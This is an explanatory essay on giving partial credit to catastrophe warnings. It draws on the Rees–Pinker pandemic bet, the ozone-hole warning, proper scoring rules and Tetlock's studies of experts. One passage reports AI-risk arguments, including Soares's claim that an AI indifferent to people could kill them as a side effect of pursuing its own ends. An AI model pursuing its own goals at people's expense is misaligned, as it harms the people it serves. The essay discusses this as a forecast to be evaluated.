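# Partial credit for catastrophe warnings that were right about the danger but wrong about its timing, size or form

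## What a warning says and what it can get right

A warning here is a public claim that a harmful event may happen by a stated mechanism, usually with advice on what to do about it. Some warnings about catastrophes are right about the danger but wrong about its timing, size or form. Partial credit is a mark between full success and failure for these warnings. Meteorologists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed ways of marking claims that were nearly right, and their proposals often conflict.

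Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, first wrote about the hazards of biotechnology in 2002. On the website Long Bets, he bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident as harmful as an attack. Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, took the other side in 2017 for $400. COVID-19 came within the time allowed and was well above the threshold. But *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together, explains that Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics. Nobody could yet prove whether this one was natural.

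In the other case, writers on AI safety spent much of the 2010s worrying about machines that pursue goals. The purest version of the worry was the utility maximiser, an agent that ranks all outcomes consistently and always acts to get the highest-ranked one it can. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes long scholarly arguments over three designs: an agent that pursues a goal without further human intervention, a genie that follows orders and an oracle that answers questions. Large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, came instead. A pseudonymous writer called Janus argued in September 2022 that such models were none of the three. Within months millions of people were talking to ChatGPT, which seemed mostly to be trying to help.

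Rees deserves a mark somewhere between "wrong" and "right." A biological catastrophe arrived within the time he predicted, in a world that he and Pinker both describe as underprepared, so it would be harsh to mark him the same as somebody who expected no disaster. But Pinker also thought natural pandemics were an ever-present threat, and would have refused the bet if it had covered them. Rees differed from him in claiming that people would cause the disaster, and that claim is the part in doubt.

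The AI warnings raise a slightly different problem from COVID-19, where the harm is certain and the cause is in dispute. With AI, a possible cause has arrived in an unexpected form, but the harm remains a forecast. Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023) dismissed the alarm with the line "It's just a chatbot, dude." Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of the warning, still held to it on the podcast Clearer Thinking when the host pointed out how helpful chatbots seem. He claims that an AI which cares nothing for people, and uses the world's resources for its own ends, tends to kill them as a side effect. A polite chatbot neither refutes nor confirms that claim.

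### The parts of a warning

It helps to split a warning into its separate claims before scoring it. For example, *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that forecast protests in ten Latin American countries. Each alert listed when and where a protest would happen, which group would protest and why, along with a probability. A judge could check each entry separately against newspaper reports.

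Catastrophe warnings need a somewhat different list: mechanism, agent or trigger, date, size, form and advised remedy. The mechanism is the causal process that is supposed to produce the harm, and the agent or trigger is whoever or whatever sets it off. Form describes the whole event, including the agent, the system involved and the path to harm. The agent also has its own row below because both warnings were, or may have been, wrong about it. The advised remedy is what the warner wanted people to do.

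| Part | Rees's warning | COVID-19 | Warnings of utility-maximising AI | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Malice or carelessness releases a pathogen, which spreads | A pathogen spread worldwide; its source is in dispute | An AI uses the world's resources for its own ends and people die as a side effect | No such catastrophe so far |
| Agent or trigger | Terrorists, a deranged loner or a careless laboratory | An animal host or a laboratory accident | A utility maximiser | A text predictor that works as an assistant |
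| Date | Six months beginning by the end of 2020 | 2020 | Often none | In wide use since late 2022 |
| Size | One million casualties | Well over one million deaths | Up to all of humanity | No event to compare |
| Form | A single man-made release | A worldwide coronavirus outbreak | An agent, genie or oracle | A chatbot |
| Advised remedy | Secure and monitor laboratories | Bears on the cause only if a laboratory was the source | Find the safest design and align it | Relevance in dispute |

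If the trigger was an animal, Rees was wrong about the trigger and partly wrong about the mechanism and form, and laboratory security would not have prevented the outbreak. The error would not affect the date or size he gave. Because the rows are not independent, a scheme that counts matching rows can deduct several marks for one mistake.

The date row also combines two separate quantities. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* defined lead time as the number of days between the forecast and the first news report of the event, and treated it separately from the gap between the predicted and actual dates. A longer lead time is better because it leaves more time to prepare, while a larger gap is worse. Calling a forecaster "early" can therefore be praise for his lead time or criticism of his predicted date.

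People retelling a warning can easily leave out how large a danger it described. Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, published *The Precipice* as COVID-19 was spreading, and Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* discussed it in March 2020. The critical essay series *Exaggerating the risks* gives his odds of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's future, as 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. COVID-19 was a terrible pandemic but nowhere near an existential catastrophe, so it is barely a test of Ord's odds, though a reader who remembered only "worry about engineered pathogens" might think it was.

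### Accuracy, advice and the person

People arguing about whether a warner deserves credit often fail to separate three questions: whether the claim was accurate, whether the advice was useful, and whether the warner is reliable enough to listen to next time.

In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three ways a weather forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster really thinks, quality (or accuracy) is the match between the forecast and what is observed, and value is the benefit decision makers get from using it. Consistency is closer to honesty than to reliability, since a forecaster can sincerely report bad judgements throughout a career.

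A forecast of poor quality can still be valuable. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather specialists, gives the example of a model that correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. Its forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, although it might be very valuable to whoever issues the public forecast. By contrast, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is accurate but of little use.

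Rees's warning may resemble the thunderstorm example. Stocks of protective equipment and fast vaccine development help whether a virus comes from a laboratory or a bat. Advice aimed at laboratories depends more on the source, so a warner who gives both kinds could earn credit for one and none for the other. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported that some participants at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risk urged policymakers, more generally, to prepare for categories of disaster instead of individual types.

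Being accurate or giving useful advice once does not establish much about the person who gave the warning. Coming close once in forty alarms is weaker evidence of skill than coming close once in two. The working group cautions that verification results for rare events rest on small samples, and catastrophes are very rare.

### Scoring a probability

For accuracy, at least, forecasters have a numerical method. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome set at 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better:

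Brier score = (p − y)²

In the 2008 survey, the median respondent put the chance of a natural pandemic killing at least a million people before 2100 at 60%. If we treat that as one person's forecast and assume COVID-19 was natural, the event has happened and the forecast's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the century had ended with no such pandemic, the score would have been (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time.

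The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, as in Wheatcroft's (2019) *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, the 60% forecast scores −log₂(0.6) = 0.74 if the pandemic comes and −log₂(0.4) = 1.32 if it does not. Again, lower is better. The score differs most from the Brier score at the extremes. A forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen gets a Brier score of 1, the worst available, but an infinite logarithmic score.

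Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to a 1950 paper in which Brier looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". This property matters a great deal for warnings because the people who issue them have a temptation to exaggerate.

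A warner who privately believes that a disaster has a 60% chance can say 60%, or she can say 90% or even 100% to get attention. Her expected penalty is 0.6 times the penalty if the disaster comes plus 0.4 times the penalty if it does not. Under the Brier score, this equals 0.24 plus the square of her exaggeration (the probability she states minus 0.6), so her expected penalty is lowest when she says 60%. The same calculation gives the other columns.

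| Probability she states | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error | Right-or-wrong mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 1.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.40 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Absolute error, the distance between probability and outcome, is not proper, because a forecaster does best under it by claiming certainty. The right-or-wrong mark depends only on whether her probability fell on the correct side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes it as proper but not strictly proper, because honest reporting gives her the best expected mark but exaggeration can do equally well.

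Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so somebody still has to choose the rule. Wheatcroft adds that a single outcome cannot show which of two forecasts was better. If a football match really has a 90% chance of a home win, a 90% forecast is better than a 100% forecast, even though the 100% forecast scores better when the home side wins. Catastrophe warnings have this problem because there is usually only one outcome to score them against.

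Most people who issue warnings never state a probability, and neither did Rees. He made an even bet, which makes financial sense only for someone who thinks the chance is at least 50%, but the stake was $400 and the winnings were going to charity, so the bet is weak evidence of what he believed.

### What an all-or-nothing mark throws away

Even a scoring rule that accounts for degrees of confidence, such as the Brier score, does not solve the problem of the near miss, because somebody must still declare that the event happened or did not. Suppose one person had given a 50% probability to Rees's event and another had given 50% to an asteroid killing a million people by 2020. If COVID-19 was natural, both get a Brier score of 0.25, even though the first warning matched the date, the size and the general kind of harm and the second matched nothing.

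Counting a warning as right only if every part holds also penalizes detail. A warner who is 80% sure of each of five independent parts should expect all five to hold only about 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). Dropping four of them raises the chance of success to 80% but leaves a warning too vague to act on. Pinker relied on a similar point in his side of the bet, arguing that "the odds are stacked against" an extreme and specific category of event that has never happened before. Those odds are a good reason to doubt a detailed warning in advance, but a poor reason to treat all errors of detail as equal afterwards.

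The result can also depend on a feature that nobody can observe. In December 2024 the science writer Matt Ridley, who thinks that Rees was right, reported that Pinker expected to win the bet even though Pinker himself put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) conceded that his winning "does not resolve the scientific question".

The protest forecasters gave partial credit for near misses, with up to one point each for date, location, type of event and population (the group protesting). The date score fell by a seventh of a point for each day of error, reaching zero at seven days. An alert with a date three days off, the right city, the right type of protest and the wrong group would earn 0.57 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.57 out of 4, compared with zero under all-or-nothing scoring. But an alert for the wrong country could not count as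 a match.

There are at least six ways to grade a warning such as Rees's. One grades how useful the advice was, the others grade the claim itself, and none directly grades the person who gave the warning.

- No credit: the event as worded did not happen, so the warning failed.
- Marks per feature: judge the mechanism, agent, date, size and other parts separately, then add up the marks.
- Closeness to the truth: ask how near a false claim comes to the whole truth on the question, a property that philosophers call truthlikeness.
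- Distance-sensitive scores: reward probability placed near the true outcome more than probability placed far from it.
- Improvement on a baseline: give credit only for beating the probability an informed person would have given without the warning, usually from past frequency.
- Usefulness of the advice: ask whether people who followed it would have been better off when the actual event came.

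## When the event that came is the danger that was warned of

Judging whether a warning was accurate requires first deciding whether the event that came is the one the warner meant. COVID-19 and the release of an engineered virus can both be labelled "pandemic", but a shared label is a weak test of whether they are the same danger, because "mass-casualty event" also covers both, along with earthquakes and famines.

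A stronger test is whether the same causal process produced both events. Machamer, Darden and Craver, in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, describe a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they produce regular changes. In a pandemic, the entities include a pathogen and its hosts, and the activities include infection and travel. Medicine gives a reason to sort events by mechanism. A disease's symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment tend to occur together, and de Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, argues that an underlying mechanism explains why. A doctor who has identified the mechanism can therefore infer far more about a patient than one who knows only that the patient has a fever. Similarly, people who know what caused one catastrophe know something about how to prevent others with the same cause.

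The causal test gives a mixed result for pandemics because an engineered virus and a bat virus reach people in different ways but then spread among them in much the same way. If someone warned that the world was unprepared for any fast-spreading pathogen, a natural pandemic is the danger she described, because her argument was about the spread. It is a different event from the one she described if she argued that a lone fanatic could soon build a virus, since that argument was about the origin.

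### Credit as improvement on a baseline

A broader description makes a hit more likely but says less about the world. One way to account for both effects is to measure how far the warner improved on the baseline:

Credit = log₂(p / b)

Here p is the probability of the event under the warner's view, and b is the baseline, its probability without her warning. She earns one bit if the event was twice as likely under her view as under the baseline, nothing if it was equally likely, and a negative amount if it was less likely. The formula equals the baseline's logarithmic score minus hers. Since she cannot change the baseline, honest reporting is still her best policy.

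If an event has a baseline probability of b, a correct warning can score at most log₂(1/b) bits, even if the warner was certain. That is 6.6 bits when b is 1%, 1.6 bits at 33%, and 0.15 bits at 90%. Making a warning vaguer therefore raises the chance of a hit but lowers the most that a hit can score.

In this invented example, pandemics killing more than a million people have come four times in about a century, all of them natural. That is 0.4 per decade, and if they arrive at random, the chance of at least one in a given decade is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. A warner puts that chance at 60%, with 50 percentage points for an engineered pandemic and 10 for a natural one. A natural pandemic then comes.

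The same forecast of the same event can gain or lose credit depending on how the scorer describes the event. If the scorer calls it "a pandemic", the warner's credit is log₂(0.60/0.33), a gain of 0.86 bits. If the scorer calls it "a natural pandemic", her credit is log₂(0.10/0.33), a loss of 1.7 bits.

How she arrived at 60% matters a great deal. Another warner might reach the same figure by keeping the historical 33% for natural pandemics and adding 27 points for engineered ones.

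| Forecast | Natural | Engineered | Credit for "a pandemic" | Credit for "a natural pandemic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33% | Close to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warner who discounts natural pandemics | 10% | 50% | +0.86 bits | −1.7 bits |
| Warner who adds engineered ones on top | 33% | 27% | +0.86 bits | 0 |

The warner in the middle row loses because she claimed that natural pandemics were less likely than history suggests. Under this formula, stressing engineered pandemics does not by itself lower a warner's score. Judging real pandemic warners therefore depends on what they said about both natural and engineered outbreaks.

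The two scores for the middle row also conflict less than they appear to. Her −1.7 bits combine a gain of 0.86 for expecting a pandemic and a loss of 2.6 for being wrong about its source. The loss comes from log₂(1/6) ≈ −2.6, because she gave natural causes only one sixth of her total probability for a pandemic, while the baseline gave them practically all of it. Publishing both parts is more informative than arguing about which description is correct.

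The baseline is a weak point. Past frequency gives a usable number for natural pandemics, but it gives zero for anything that has never happened, and with a baseline of zero, anyone who gave the event any chance at all would earn infinite credit when it came. Someone therefore has to choose a small number by judgement, and the credit depends on that choice. If an engineered pandemic had come, a warner who gave it a 50% chance would have earned 5.6 bits with a baseline of 1% and 9.0 bits with a baseline of 0.1%.

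### Who chooses the description

Neither the warner nor her critics should choose how to describe the event after it happens, because the choice affects her credit too much. Suppose that someone with no special knowledge of pandemics accepts the baseline of 33%, and that influenza and coronaviruses are equally likely sources, at 16.5% each. On a hunch, she puts 30% on influenza and 3% on a coronavirus.

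If influenza comes, she can ask for credit for "an influenza pandemic" and get 0.86 bits. If a coronavirus comes, she can say that she had warned of a pandemic, and get zero. On average she gains about 0.4 bits per pandemic from a guess with no knowledge behind it. If she had to accept the narrow description both times, she would lose 2.5 bits when a coronavirus came, and 0.8 bits on average. A critic can cheat in the opposite direction by insisting on narrow descriptions only when the details turn out wrong.

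A warner can avoid this problem by writing the description down before the event, preferably with somebody who disagrees, as Rees and Pinker did. But a wording fixed in advance can still depend on a fact that nobody can establish, as theirs did, and most warnings have no agreed wording. In those cases it is probably fairest to define the danger by the cause her argument relied on, in words she used before the event. Reporting the score for a broader description as well lets readers see how much of the credit depends on the choice.

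### The ozone hole

The ozone layer is a hard case. Two chemists correctly identified a danger and its cause, but neither they nor anyone else predicted the event that made their warning famous.

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of the atmosphere's ozone is in the stratosphere, between about 10 and 50 km up, where it absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1973 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, began studying what happened to these gases after their release.

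Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, describes how they checked the usual ways in which the lower atmosphere gets rid of a gas. Sunlight breaks up colored gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and reactive molecules destroy most gases that contain carbon-hydrogen bonds. None of these removes CFCs. The gases would therefore drift for decades until they reached a height of about 30 km, where strong ultraviolet light would break off chlorine atoms. Two reactions would follow:

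Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). A free oxygen atom then releases the chlorine, which can destroy more ozone. One chlorine atom can remove about a thousand ozone molecules before a reaction with methane temporarily interrupts the cycle. Molina and Rowland published the mechanism in 1974. They calculated that if emissions stayed at their 1972 level, the stratosphere would eventually lose 10% or more of its ozone, and they recommended a worldwide ban on CFCs.

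Measurements soon confirmed parts of this. In 1975 two research groups collected air with balloons and found that the concentration of one common CFC fell with height as Molina and Rowland had calculated. Their estimates of how long the gases last in the atmosphere have also held up.

Estimates of the damage were much less stable. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences and National Research Council had put the eventual loss at 16.5%, up from 7.5% in a 1976 report. A British government report doubted that anyone understood the subject well enough for such figures to mean much. The academy then lowered its estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in early 1984. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered* described this as the "successive downgrading" of a danger. Anyone judging the warning that spring would have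 had good reason to grade it poorly on size.

In May 1985 Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported, in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably. At their station, Halley Bay, the October average had dropped from between 300 and 320 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead, in the 1960s to below 200. They pointed out that recent models predicting small changes for at least a decade simulated the air at 30° north, and that people often accepted the results as global estimates "by default". By 1987 the Antarctic had lost more than half of its total springtime ozone, and 95% at some heights. Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, acknowledge that none of the chemical models had predicted a change of this size.

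The 1974 reactions could not have caused the hole by themselves. The second reaction needs free oxygen atoms, which sunlight produces, and the Sun over Antarctica in early spring is too low to produce many. The ozone loss also occurred between about 12 and 24 km up, below the 35 to 40 km where Molina and Rowland had expected chlorine to matter most.

### How scientists identified the cause

Researchers proposed three explanations for the ozone loss over Antarctica, and Hartmann and colleagues describe the measurements that decided between them. One group of theorists thought the winds had changed, so that ozone-poor air was rising from below. That air would also have carried more nitrous oxide and CFCs, but measurements from aircraft flying out of Chile in August and September 1987 showed that these gases stayed roughly steady while ozone fell sharply.

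Other theorists thought that solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which had sunk and destroyed the ozone. But measurements from the aircraft showed unusually low levels of these oxides.

The remaining explanation, chlorine from human-made chemicals, required a lot of chlorine monoxide where the ozone was disappearing. The aircraft measured more than 100 times the amount found at middle latitudes. Rowland describes two flights that are particularly convincing together. On 23 August, when sunlight had only just returned, chlorine monoxide was already high but ozone had hardly changed. By 16 September, about two thirds of the ozone at that height had gone, and ozone was low almost exactly where chlorine monoxide was high.

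The missing chemistry takes place on the surfaces of clouds:

1. In the dark winter, the air over Antarctica becomes cold enough for clouds of nitric acid and ice to form in the stratosphere.
2. Two compounds that normally keep chlorine inactive, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas.
3. The nitric acid from this reaction stays in the particles. That leaves little nitrogen dioxide in the air to make the chlorine inactive again.
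4. When the Sun returns, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone and form chlorine monoxide.
5. There is so much chlorine monoxide that its molecules pair up. Sunlight breaks the pairs apart and frees the chlorine atoms, so the cycle no longer needs free oxygen atoms.

Rowland's colleague Sato had found in 1984 that chlorine nitrate reacts very quickly with hydrogen chloride and with water in laboratory vessels. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, which Rowland wrote with Solomon, Garcia and others, noted that the loss had grown smoothly since about 1975, and only in spring. Rowland later explained that models could not even roughly account for such rapid losses without the chlorine nitrate reactions.

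### What the warning got right

The 1974 warning and the Antarctic hole compare as follows.

| Part | Warning by Molina and Rowland | Antarctic hole |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Chlorine from CFCs | Chlorine from CFCs, with a small contribution from bromine |
| Chemistry | Chlorine monoxide reacts with free oxygen atoms | Clouds activate the chlorine, and chlorine monoxide reacts mainly with itself |
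| Height | Mostly 35 to 40 km | About 12 to 24 km |
| Place and season | A global average | Antarctica in spring |
| Size | 10% or more of all stratospheric ozone, eventually | More than half of the ozone overhead by 1987 |
| Date | Over many decades | Rapid loss from the late 1970s |
| Advised remedy | Stop releasing CFCs | Stop releasing CFCs |

Only the source and the remedy match, although wording the table differently could change the number of matching rows. The warning still deserves a good deal of credit, because the source it named caused the hole and its other errors concern how the chlorine destroyed ozone. The size row also compares a global figure with a regional one, so the hole does not show that the 10% estimate was too low.

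From the mechanism alone, people could have predicted that more CFCs would mean more active chlorine and less ozone, and that the damage would continue for decades after emissions stopped because the gases last so long. Knowing to look at Antarctica in September also required knowledge of the cold, the clouds and the chemistry on cloud surfaces. Molina and Rowland had based their calculations entirely on reactions between gases, and they admitted in 1974 that scientists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine might react on particles in the stratosphere.

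Nobody stated a probability for the hole in advance, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in 1974 somebody who accepted the chlorine mechanism would have given a 1% chance to a severe regional loss of ozone by 1990, and somebody who had never heard of it would have given 0.1%. Under the baseline formula, the believer scores log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, despite having thought the event very unlikely. The pandemic warner who discounted natural outbreaks gets a negative score, because her view gave the actual event a lower probability than the baseline did.

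### Can any mechanism be made to fit?

A skeptic could object that the ozone warning counts as correct only because its defenders describe it more broadly than the 1974 paper did. The paper described chlorine monoxide reacting with oxygen atoms, whereas "chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone" is just broad enough to cover the ozone hole. If warnings can be broadened this way, somebody who warned of engineered viruses could say that the real mechanism was a pathogen spreading through an unprepared world. Somebody who warned of utility-maximising AI could say that it was a machine doing something its makers did not intend, which also describes any software bug.

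Philosophers have no agreed rule for deciding whether the event that came is the danger that was warned of. Carl Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that convention plays an unavoidable part in deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that the standards philosophers of mechanism have offered for causes, parts and levels of explanation are still "promissory notes".

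The best reply is that a mechanism must rule something out. The chlorine explanation ruled out an ozone hole with ordinary amounts of chlorine monoxide, and the 1987 flights could have found one. If rising air had caused the hole, "ozone depletion" would still have been an accurate label, but Molina and Rowland would have deserved no credit for the hole. But "a pathogen spreads through an unprepared world" fits almost every pandemic, so it cannot distinguish a warner who understood the origin of this one from someone who merely expected a pandemic. The baseline formula gives the same result. Machines constantly do things their makers did not intend, so the baseline for that event is close to 100% and the credit for predicting it is close to zero.

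This reply does not remove all the freedom Craver describes. The narrow 1974 cycle also ruled things out, and it failed to explain the hole, though it appears to operate higher up, where ground measurements in Antarctica in 1986 found a separate layer of chlorine monoxide at the heights the cycle predicts. A judge can reasonably mark the narrow version wrong about the hole and the broad version right. The broad version should count for more here, because Molina and Rowland were already relying on it when they asked for a ban. Their argument required chlorine from CFCs to destroy ozone, but it did not depend on which reaction released the chlorine afterwards.

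## How forecasters and outside judges have marked near misses

Few warners write down in advance exactly what would count as right, so someone usually has to judge the forecast after the event, often the forecaster. Philip Tetlock, a social psychologist now at the Wharton School, spent almost twenty years asking political experts for predictions and returning to them once the outcomes were known. His experts mostly made forecasts about governments and borders, not catastrophes, but he collected enough of them to show how people judge their own predictions, which is hard to learn from a handful of disasters.

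### Experts marking themselves

Tetlock's 1998 paper, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, is about claims that history almost took another course. A belief-system defence is a reply that lets an expert keep a theory after a forecast based on it has failed. For the paper's second study, Tetlock asked specialists to forecast whether, over the next five years, the Communist Party would keep power in the Soviet Union, white minority rule would last in South Africa and Quebec would leave Canada. When the five years were up, he interviewed them again and asked how far they agreed, on a nine-point scale, that the outcome that had not occurred "almost happened", and whether bad luck with timing explained the result.

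| Statement | Mean agreement, wrong forecasters | Mean agreement, right forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It almost happened (Soviet Union) | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| It almost happened (South Africa) | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| It almost happened (Canada) | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Bad luck on timing (overall) | 6.1 | 4.5 |

Specialists who had expected the Communist Party to survive could point to the coup of August 1991, when hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and held power for about three days. Specialists who had expected the Party to fall thought the coup had been much further from succeeding. The two groups disagreed about what could have happened, and no archive can completely settle that. *When Disaster Almost Strikes, Who Takes the Heat?*, a 2026 article by Chandrasekaran, quotes the psychologist Neal Roese making a similar point about politics, that people may disagree about how plausible the imagined alternatives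 are as well as about the facts.

Canada is different because a public vote count showed how close the outcome was. In October 1995 Quebec voted against sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%, and specialists who had correctly predicted that the country would hold together mostly agreed that it had nearly broken up. The forecasters who were wrong gave similar ratings for all three countries (7.0, 7.1 and 7.6), while the ratings from those who were right rose from 4.1 to 6.8. Three countries are a small sample, but this suggests that a wrong forecaster's claim to have been nearly right is weak evidence, since he would probably have made it anyway.

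The forecasters who were right were not neutral judges either. In the paper's first study, experts resisted the idea that history had nearly gone another way when that idea threatened a theory they liked. Tetlock called this the "I was not almost wrong" defence. So the low rating of 4.1 for the Soviet Union may be biased too, and it is unclear from the gap between the groups how much of the error came from each.

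The failed forecasts also did little to the experts' confidence. Wrong forecasters rated their confidence at 6.5 on average, and right forecasters at 6.8.

Tetlock cautions that these defences may sometimes be justified, as an invented example shows. Before the Quebec vote, Anna gives a 60% chance to independence, 20% to a narrow defeat and 20% to a comfortable one. Ben gives 5%, 5% and 90%. The result is a narrow defeat. Ben does better on whether Quebec would leave, because he gave 95% to its staying and Anna gave 40%. But Anna gave the narrow defeat four times the probability that Ben did. By the logarithmic measure, she beats him by two bits on the three-outcome question and loses by about 1.2 bits on the two-outcome one.

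Anna therefore deserves some credit for saying "it almost happened", because a near miss was more likely on her view than on Ben's. If she had given 60% to independence and 40% to a comfortable defeat, the close vote would have surprised her at least as much as it surprised him, and she could claim no credit.

### Giving experts part of the credit they claim

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers the whole project. The experts usually gave a probability to each of three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining. This design makes it clear what an uninformed guess would have scored, because someone who spreads his belief evenly gives each outcome 33%. Tetlock called such a guesser a chimp.

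Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that "being right or wrong is a matter of degree" under this method. He meant degrees of probability. Partial credit for a near miss also requires putting the outcome on a scale.

Experts who had done badly wanted that second step. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, lists seven defences that they used:

- The question was not a fair test of the theory.
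- An unlikely shock from outside upset the forecast.
- The predicted event almost happened.
- The forecast was right but the timing was off.
- Politics is hopelessly unpredictable.
- It was the right mistake to make.
- It was bad luck.

The defences that matter most for catastrophe warnings are off-on-timing, the close call and the "right mistake". An expert who claims the right mistake accepts that she overestimated a danger but argues that underestimating it would have been worse. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, sums this up as better safe than sorry.

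The "right mistake" defence excuses a false alarm much better than it excuses an exaggerated probability. Suppose that precautions cost 1 unit and would completely prevent a disaster costing 20. They are worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 5%, so a person who thought it was 10% was right to urge them even if nothing happened. But the same reasoning doesn't justify saying that the chance was 60%, because she could have reported 10% and recommended the same precautions.

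Tetlock handled claims of a near miss with fuzzy sets, in which an event can belong partly instead of only fully or not at all, so Quebec's independence could count as partly having happened. He gave experts part of the credit they claimed and checked how much that changed the comparison between groups.

Tetlock's most important comparison was between two styles of thinking, which he named after an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea, while foxes draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that, on an accuracy measure where higher is better, hedgehogs scored −0.025, random guessing −0.01 and foxes 0.015. Foxes were still well below the best statistical models, which scored 0.07.

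Partial credit helped hedgehogs more than foxes because the hedgehogs had more misses to excuse. But according to LeCompte, only implausibly large adjustments completely closed the gap between the two groups. Tetlock also tried giving extra credit for bold predictions that came true and adjusting for how hard the questions were, but neither let the hedgehogs catch up.

A simplified version of the adjustment, with invented numbers, shows why its size matters. A hedgehog makes ten predictions at 90% and six come true. A fox makes ten at 70% and seven come true. When a predicted event fails to happen, the judge forgives a share c of the error before squaring it:

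Penalty for a miss = (p × (1 − c))²

| Share of each miss forgiven | Hedgehog's average Brier score | Fox's average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 43% | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The judge must forgive 43% of the error on every miss by either forecaster, including misses that were nowhere near coming true, for the hedgehog and the fox to score equally. If the judge forgives only the hedgehog's misses, about 21% is enough.

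Collins reports that experts commonly called their own wrong predictions near misses, but almost none of them offered the same excuse to a rival who had predicted something that failed to happen. Some hedgehogs also argued that Tetlock's time limits were too short, because the long-term direction of the world was clear even if particular events were not. Collins replies that the hedgehogs held very different ideologies, so at most a few of them could be right about the long term. A socialist and a free-market libertarian could use this excuse equally well, so it is not evidence for either one's views.

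Forgiveness also weakens the ordinary Brier score's incentive to report probabilities honestly. Suppose a warner privately believes there is a 60% chance of disaster, and knows that a judge will reduce her error by 20% before squaring it if the disaster does not happen. She then gets the best expected score by saying 70%. If the judge reduces her error by 43%, she does best by saying 82%.

The defences also affect what experts learn. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives the amount by which forecasters should revise their beliefs after a prediction fails or succeeds. LeCompte reports that foxes made about the same share of the required revision after failed forecasts (59%) as after successful ones (60%), while hedgehogs made only 19% of it after failures but 80% after successes.

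Suppose an expert is 70% sure of her theory, and an event has an 80% chance if she is right and a 20% chance if a rival theory is right. If the event does not happen, her confidence should fall to 37%, but it would fall only to 64% if she moved as little as Tetlock's average hedgehog. Long Now Foundation's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), a summary of a talk by Tetlock, reports that this reminded him of an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", an older term for a situation in which feedback never corrects anybody. He had watched liberals and conservatives explain away the peaceful end of the Cold War, which neither group had expected, and saw the same thing happening over Iraq.

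### Kurzweil's marks and other people's

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor known for predicting rapid progress in computing. In his 2010 essay *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he marked 147 of his own predictions for 2009.

| Kurzweil's mark | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

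Ray Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was only a year or two late. His admirers often repeat his 86% success rate, which counts these predictions along with the entirely correct ones.

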